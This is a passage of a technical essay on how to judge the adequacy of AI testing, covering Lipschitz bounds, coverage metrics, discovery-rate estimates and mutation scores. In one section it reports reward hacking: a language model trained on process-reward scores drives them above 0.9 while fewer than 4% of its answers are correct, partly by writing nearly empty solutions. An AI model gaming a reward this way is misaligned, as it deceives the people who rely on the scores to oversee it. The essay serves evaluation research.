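*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines the Lipschitz constant as the steepest slope anywhere in the domain. Measuring slopes at sample points can only underestimate it, and a guarantee needs an upper bound. For an ordinary layered network, multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is usually much larger than the true constant.

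Finding a useful Lipschitz constant is harder still for process reward models, because they are built from transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Standard attention, the operation by which a transformer relates the words of a text to one another, has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be any numbers, because its slope can grow without limit. The number of texts up to a given length is finite, so a constant exists for them, but it may be far too large to be useful. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those for convolutional networks, an older design common in image recognition.

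*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) changed the design of attention and kept the weights small, so that a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant held throughout training. A language model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21% of the next words or word pieces correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When the constraint was relaxed enough to match the ordinary model, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. Numbers inside the network stayed small in practice, so its true constant may be far lower, but that observation doesn't prove a lower bound. The bound also applies to changes in the network's output rather than in the severity of an exploit, so a tester would still have to derive a bound on severity from it.

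A model can be large and still have a controlled Lipschitz constant. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes image classifiers with billions of parameters that are designed this way. Their guarantees cover small changes to the pixels of a given image, for which distance is easy to define, but don't extend to every image a user might submit.

The number of tests needed to achieve a given covering radius grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the tester wants every possible input to be within 0.1 of a tested one on every number. Five evenly spaced values per number are enough, so inputs with two numbers require 25 tests, but inputs with 20 numbers require about 95 trillion. *ModelGuard* (2021), a tool that checks models while they run, rejects a uniform grid for this reason.

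For text, it isn't clear what to measure. Changing one digit in a solution can make the answer wrong, while a complete rewording may change nothing that matters. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes a workable and meaningful notion of neighbouring texts as an open problem. The researchers studied classifiers that flag harmful prompts, and avoided the problem by proving statements only about the last step of the network. They drew boxes around the internal representations of known harmful prompts and calculated whether the classifier would flag every point inside. For all three classifiers, every box contained points that would not be flagged. But the researchers couldn't turn those points back into text, so the points may not correspond to any prompt. For the largest classifier, a single box contained the representations of only 23% of the harmful prompts they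 had held back, so even if every point in the box had been flagged, the guarantee would not have covered most of those prompts.

Some systems don't satisfy the Lipschitz condition. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (2026) simulates a cart that stops instantly when it hits a wall. A tiny difference in position decides whether its speed drops to zero, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists. The lunar lander may have the same problem, since a slightly different starting force can turn a safe landing into a crash.

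### An average over cells is not an average over use

A tester who has established a ceiling for every repaired cell can still claim the first two limits, on the average severity over cells and on the share of bad cells, without a covering radius or a Lipschitz constant. Visited coverage isn't enough, because a passing test doesn't put a ceiling on the rest of its cell. Shihab and Afrin don't have such ceilings for their real models either, so even these two limits remain conditional for those models.

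The average counts each cell equally, whereas users don't. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, write the failure rate in use as

sum over all cells of (share of use in the cell) × (failure rate in the cell).

In an appendix, Shihab and Afrin give a version of their limit that weights each cell by its share of use. Suppose 24 of 25 cells have a severity of 0 and the last has a severity of 0.8. The unweighted average is 0.032. If the last cell receives 60% of the use, the average severity in use could be as high as 0.48. If it receives 0.1%, the limit is 0.0008. These are upper limits rather than estimates, because a cell's severity is that of its worst attack and most inputs in the cell may do no harm.

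Zhao and colleagues estimated the shares of use from a dataset that they assumed to be representative, but they acknowledge that developers often balance their data so that a model learns rare categories too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also requires test inputs to represent real use. Under that condition, 299 independent tests without a harmful answer are enough to reject a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. An archive with 299 harmless elites doesn't justify the same conclusion, because its tests are neither independent nor representative of real use.

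The situations a test covers can differ greatly from those the system meets in use. In Aguilar Martín's experiment, a language model writes a program that predicts how a cart moves, and a planner uses the program to choose the cart's actions. The program passes if it agrees with the real cart on a sample of random runs. These runs rarely reach the wall, so a program that leaves out the wall often passes, and the planner then drives the cart into the wall in every episode. Aguilar Martín proved a Lipschitz guarantee for the region that the random runs cover well, but only 1.9% of the planner's queries to the program fell in that region.

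The planner searches for high rewards, so it goes where the program's errors make the reward look high. A language model in training does the same with the scores of a process reward model, so the shares of use shift towards the cells with the worst failures. When Tiwari and colleagues trained language models with these scores as the only reward, the scores rose above 0.9 while fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. With the Qwen model and the lowest step score as the grade, the language model learned to write very little, since a nearly empty solution contains few steps that could be wrong. This failure fits none of Shihab and Afrin's 25 cells, because none of their five kinds of edit removes steps from a solution.

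## What could be reported in place of a bare cell count

A tester can fill every cell and still miss a kind of failure that the grid leaves out, such as those nearly empty solutions. The tester could still report visited coverage as one line in a test report, but call the testing adequate only if other measurements support the claim. Alexander and colleagues wanted situation coverage to play a similar supporting role. Which measurements to add is an open question, but researchers have worked out several candidates in enough detail to judge them.

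### Requested, realised and valid coverage

Some developers now test self-driving software in generated worlds, where a simulator or neural network generates the traffic and continues the scene in response to the car's actions. The tester describes a situation but may get a different one. For example, a request for a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night can produce a daytime scene with only vehicles. The car may also make an emergency stop because the generated map has a gap in the road, and that stop is not evidence about the driving software.

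Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, therefore keep three lists of bins, which correspond to the cells of an archive. Requested bins are the conditions the tester asked for, and realised bins are the ones that occurred. A bin is valid if at least one run in it is plausible, is not an artefact of the simulator and does not duplicate another run. This gives three ratios:

- requested to realised = (requested bins that occurred) / (requested bins),
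- realised to valid = (valid bins) / (realised bins),
- valid coverage = (requested bins that are valid) / (requested bins).

Suppose a tester requests 20 bins. The simulator produces 16 of them and two unrequested ones, and an audit finds valid runs in 12 of the requested bins and both unrequested ones. The bare count would be 18 filled cells. The simulator produced 80% of the requested bins (16/20), 78% of the bins it produced contain valid runs (14/18), and 60% of the requested bins contain valid runs (12/20).

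Cui and colleagues also propose a stopping rule. Testing may stop when, over a recent window of runs,

- valid coverage has grown by less than a set amount,
- fewer than a set number of new kinds of valid failure have appeared,
- the uncertainty interval around the estimated failure rate is narrower than a set width, and
- artefacts are rare enough and no required bin is still missing.

The interval condition makes the rule depend on the amount of evidence. Ten failures in 100 independent runs give a 95% interval about 12 percentage points wide, while 40 failures in 400 runs give one about 6 points wide. The interval can be just as narrow around an unacceptable failure rate, so meeting the rule suggests that more runs would teach the tester little about this car, but it doesn't show that the car is safe.

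The case for auditing validity is strong because 690 of the 1,219 dangerous-looking events in one pool from a traffic simulator were artefacts. Cui and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 100 events from that pool.

| Events chosen for | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (random choice) | 23.6% | 15 | 55 |
| Coverage only | 24.3% | 17 | 58 |
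| Risk only | 9.2% | 100 | 0 |
| Coverage, risk, realism and validity | 22.9% | 99 | 0 |

More than half of the events chosen for coverage were useless as evidence. The zero in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because that method subtracts points from events already marked as artefacts.

In a larger trial, Cui and colleagues requested 360 runs from a generated-world simulator, 15 for each combination of two driving programs, two run lengths and six scene descriptions. The simulator completed 304 of them (84%). One program completed all 90 of its five-second runs, while the other completed only 58 of its 90 runs lasting seven and a half seconds. For one combination, the simulator left partial files even though the driving program had never responded, so a count of attempts would have included runs that did not test the program. Cui and colleagues treat these figures as a record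 of what the simulator delivered, and explicitly not as evidence that 304 runs are enough.

They demonstrated the stopping rule only on an artificial pool of runs. With their selection method, the rule stopped testing after 66 runs. With selection for coverage alone, it stopped after 109, but valid coverage was higher. The total number of faults was unknown, so the demonstration can't show whether 66 was too early. The rule also depends on recognising new kinds of failure, which was the weak point of the audit. On a sample of 141 events, the labels agreed exactly in only 41% of cases, mostly because of disagreement over what counts as a duplicate. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.281. The audit identified artefacts without error.

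Flattening growth is weak evidence of completion because growth can resume. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) gives an example from fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images. After ten minutes, the tests had run 70.5% of the program's statements. A statistical extrapolation predicted 71.7% at fifteen minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

### The chance that the next test opens a new cell

Instead of watching a curve, a tester can estimate how likely the next test is to reach a new cell. Suppose 5,000 independent random tests of the lander leave 12 cells that exactly one test has reached. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

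chance of a new cell = (cells reached exactly once) / (number of tests) = 12/5,000 = 0.24%.

This works because, if the 5,000 tests are put in random order, the last one opens a new cell only if no other test reached that cell. This is true of 12 of the tests, so the chance is 12 in 5,000. If the tests are independent, the next one should have about the same chance, so the tester can expect to run roughly 417 more tests before filling another cell. The calculation requires a count of the tests that landed in each cell, because the elites alone don't show this.

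Ecologists use the same estimate to judge how many species a survey has missed. Böhme applied it to fuzzing, treating each path through the program as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths in libjpeg-turbo had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 such paths remained, and the estimated chance was below 1 in a million. Relying on the time since the last discovery instead would have misled the tester both times. At 12 hours, the last new path had appeared 18 minutes earlier, although the estimate implied a new one about every minute and a half. At 24 hours, the last had appeared 31 seconds earlier, although the estimate implied a wait of 15 minutes.

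A related formula estimates how many cells the tests could reach in total, which is the missing denominator of visited coverage. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, note that computing the corresponding number for program code exactly and efficiently would amount to solving software verification. The Chao1 estimate avoids this by using rare discoveries. For a large number of tests, it is approximately

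reachable cells = filled cells + (cells reached once)² / (2 × cells reached twice).

With 1,600 filled cells, 12 reached once and 8 reached twice, the estimated total is 1,600 + 144/16 = 1,609, so the tests have filled about 99% of the cells they could reach. Böhme's figures are a reason for some caution. His counts imply a total of about 6,370 paths at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was therefore about 18% above the final one, and the 24-hour estimate was below the number of paths the fuzzer later found.

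Böhme can also turn a discovery rate into a limit on risk, because he counts a path that crashes as a different species from the same path without a crash. Any new kind of crash is then a new species, so the chance of finding one can't exceed the chance of finding a new species. Cells don't give this limit, because a new fault can appear in a cell that is already full, as it would with the test 8/4/2 in the toy calculator. A tester can partly fix this by counting combinations of cell and outcome. If exactly one test failed in each of eight well-visited cells, adding those eight to the 12 cells reached once makes the estimate 20/5,000, or 0.4%. This estimate covers the first failure in a filled cell, but not a second fault in a cell that already has a failure.

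A discovery rate doesn't indicate how bad the undiscovered behaviour might be either. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) describes a way to estimate this by extrapolating the largest difference in cost from the differences seen during testing. Unlike the calculation that uses a covering radius and a Lipschitz constant, this method doesn't give a bound.

### A search that learns from its own tests

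The shuffling argument fails for MAP-Elites because the order of its tests matters. When a test opens a new cell, the search may select that test and mutate it, and many of the mutated copies land in the same cell. Soon more than one test has reached the cell, so the estimate falls. But the new elite may have brought several unexplored cells within reach, so the true chance of a discovery may have risen. Researchers call this adaptive bias.

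Böhme's early experiments gave reasonable estimates even for a fuzzer that adapts. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that the ordinary estimators substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers. A tester who trusts them may stop even though reaching the intended level of risk would take orders of magnitude more testing.

In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) measured the estimates with and without adaptation. In one run without it, on the font library FreeType, 59 tests had each covered some code that no other test had. The fuzzer then doubled the total number of tests, and 58 of the additional tests reached new code. The prediction was almost exact because they counted tests instead of pieces of code. Using the 425 pieces of code that only one test had run would have overstated the rate about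 sevenfold. An archive avoids this particular problem because each test falls in only one cell.

With adaptation switched on, the available corrections did badly. One counts only the code reached once since the fuzzer last stored a new input, and its estimates were at least 100 times too low on all eight programs. Another combines separate estimates for each stored input. Even Lee and Böhme's improved version of it gave estimates about 30 times too high on average. They partly blame newly stored inputs, which receive a high default estimate until the fuzzer has mutated them. An archive that keeps gaining elites would have the same problem.

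*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) proposes an experiment to test whether the bias becomes negligible once the number of elements seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that any tester could copy. The tester groups the same tests into 15-minute blocks, then into 60-minute blocks, and distrusts the estimate of the total if it changes much between the two.

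With an archive, the tester can avoid the bias more simply by stopping the search, freezing the archive and running a fresh batch of independent random tests. If none of 1,000 such tests fills a new cell, the chance that another one would is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to the random generator, which may never produce the inputs that a search would find. Böhme gives a similar example from ecology, in which a survey of the world's rain forests would miss many species if it left out Madagascar.

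### Testing the tests on known faults

All these numbers concern new behaviour. Planted faults, like the seven in Hawkins and Alexander's simulated car, show more directly whether tests find faults. A mutant is a copy of the system with one planted change. A test set kills a mutant if the mutant fails at least one test that the original passes. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

*Mutation Analysis* (2022) gives a reason why, for ordinary programs, this should reveal something about unknown faults. If a real defect behaves like one of the mutants, a test strict enough to kill that mutant would also have exposed the defect, and the developers would have fixed it. Such defects can therefore remain only where mutants survive. On this argument, more surviving mutants mean more remaining defects, although the score can't show how many.

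Planted faults can also show the stage at which tests miss a fault. Hazimeh (2026), in *The Impact of Magma*, distinguishes between reaching a bug, triggering it and detecting that it was triggered. A lander test may put the craft in a situation that a faulty policy handles wrongly, yet the craft may still land safely. That test has reached the fault without revealing it, but visited coverage would count the test in full.

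Planting realistic faults in a neural network takes a lot of computing time. DeepCrime, a tool by Humbatova and colleagues, has 24 kinds of change modelled on real mistakes that developers make in training data or training programs. Each change requires retraining the network several times, because two networks trained in the same way also differ by chance. In *TEASMA*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) found that DeepCrime took over 123 hours on a small network for handwritten digits, compared with less than 49 minutes for a tool that alters the trained network directly. The direct alterations don't resemble human mistakes, so their value depends on whether the resulting score predicts real faults.

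The score also depends on how it is calculated. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give an example with four images of digits and two mutants. Each mutant misreads at least one image, so the ordinary score is 100%. Another published formula counts how many of the ten digits each mutant misreads in the test set, and under that formula the same images score 25%.

Their answer to such differences is to find out what a score means for one particular network before relying on it:

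1. Count the network's faults by clustering the training images it misreads, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did.
2. Draw many subsets of the training data, from ones that contain almost none of the faults to ones that contain nearly all. Calculate the score and the share of faults found for each.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the share of faults from the score.
4. Calculate the score of a new test set and read the predicted share off the curve, with an interval around it.

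They tried this on seven networks and six image collections. The score was strongly related to faults, but the relation was often far from linear and its shape varied widely between networks. A score of 80% therefore has no fixed meaning across networks, even when the score is a good measure of faults.

Two of the calibrated scores resemble archive coverage. One divides a scale of how unusual an image is for the network into intervals and counts the intervals that contain at least one test. The other compresses the images into a few numbers and counts the combinations of intervals that the tests reach. After calibration, predicted and actual shares of faults were closely related for both scores (R² of at least 0.90), but the typical errors were 17 and 18 percentage points, compared with 9 for the mutation score. A count of filled compartments can therefore predict the share of faults, but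 when the prediction is 80%, the actual share could easily be 62%.

This is the most encouraging result for cell counts so far, but the subsets differed in size, so a curve based on size alone might have predicted well too. The method also assumes that the new tests resemble the training data, whereas a quality-diversity search looks for inputs that differ from it.

### Calibrating an archive

Developers could calibrate the lander archive in a similar way. Suppose they create 20 faults, for example by retraining the policy with an error in the reward or without any practice in strong sideways motion. They train five policies with each fault, and some without any fault to show how much retraining alone changes the results. They then run 30 searches of 5,000 tests each on the original policy, changing the settings so that coverage varies, and replay all the tests on the retrained policies.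 A search counts as finding a fault if, on its tests, policies with that fault fail clearly more often than the retrained policies without any fault.

Suppose searches that filled 60% of the grid found 10 to 14 of 20 planted faults, and searches that filled 80% found 13 to 17. The developers could then report that coverage was 80% and that, for this policy, grid and budget, searches with that coverage found 13 to 17 of the 20 faults. If both groups instead found 12 to 16, coverage would give no information beyond the number of tests, and the developers should leave it out of any claim about adequacy. They should replay every test, not just the elites, so that the test sets stay equal in size.

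Replaying 150,000 tests on 100 faulty policies takes 15 million simulations, a hundred times as many as the searches used. This is feasible for a lunar lander but perhaps not for a car in a detailed simulator, where a single run can take minutes. The result would also apply only to faults like the planted ones. Developers can partly check whether it extends to other faults by leaving out a whole kind, such as all errors in the reward, and seeing whether the curve from the remaining faults predicts how many of the omitted ones the tests find.

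The table compares what a tester could claim with each measurement.

| Measurement | Claim it supports | Data it needs | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visited coverage | Valid tests have run in this share of the cells | The grid and a validity check | No known link to faults |
| Valid coverage of requests | The requested conditions occurred and gave usable evidence | A list of requests and an audit of every run | People disagree about duplicates |
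| Discovery rate | The next test from the same source will probably not open a new cell | The number of tests in each cell | Adaptive search biases it |
| Mutation score | The tests reveal this share of the planted faults | Faulty versions of the system | Planted faults may not resemble real ones |
| Calibrated coverage | Coverage at this level went with this share of known faults | Faulty versions and many test sets of equal size | Applies to one system, grid and search |

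### Each new number can become a target

If visited coverage loses its value once a search is rewarded for it, the same can happen to any of the replacements listed here.

The discovery rate is the easiest to manipulate. If a tester runs each of the 5,000 lander tests twice, no cell has exactly one test, and the estimated chance of a new cell drops from 0.24% to zero. Valid coverage rises if the tester requests only conditions that the simulator handles well, or judges duplicates leniently. A mutation score rises if the mutants are easy to kill, which is why one of the tools that Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe discards mutants that more than a fifth of the inputs expose. DeepMetis, a test generator that Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues presented in 2021, searches for inputs that kill the mutants an existing test set has missed. This is a sensible way to improve a test set, but the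 score on those mutants is then no longer an independent check.

The objection applies less to killed mutants than to filled cells. A search can fill a cell with a harmless test, but to kill a mutant it must find a test that the mutant fails and the original passes. Optimising for killed mutants therefore at least produces tests that can distinguish a faulty system from a sound one. Reporting several numbers together also helps somewhat, because inflating one doesn't always inflate the others. For example, running every test twice improves the discovery rate but kills no further mutants in a deterministic simulator, and easy requests raise valid coverage without revealing more planted faults.

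Testers can further protect a measurement by keeping it separate from the search. They can fix the grid, the thresholds and the definition of a duplicate in advance, as with the external grid and the quality floor. They can also split the planted faults into two groups, using one to improve the tests while somebody else holds back the other for a final check. If developers keep revising their tests until they pass that check, they are optimising for the hidden faults too, and somebody has to plant new ones.
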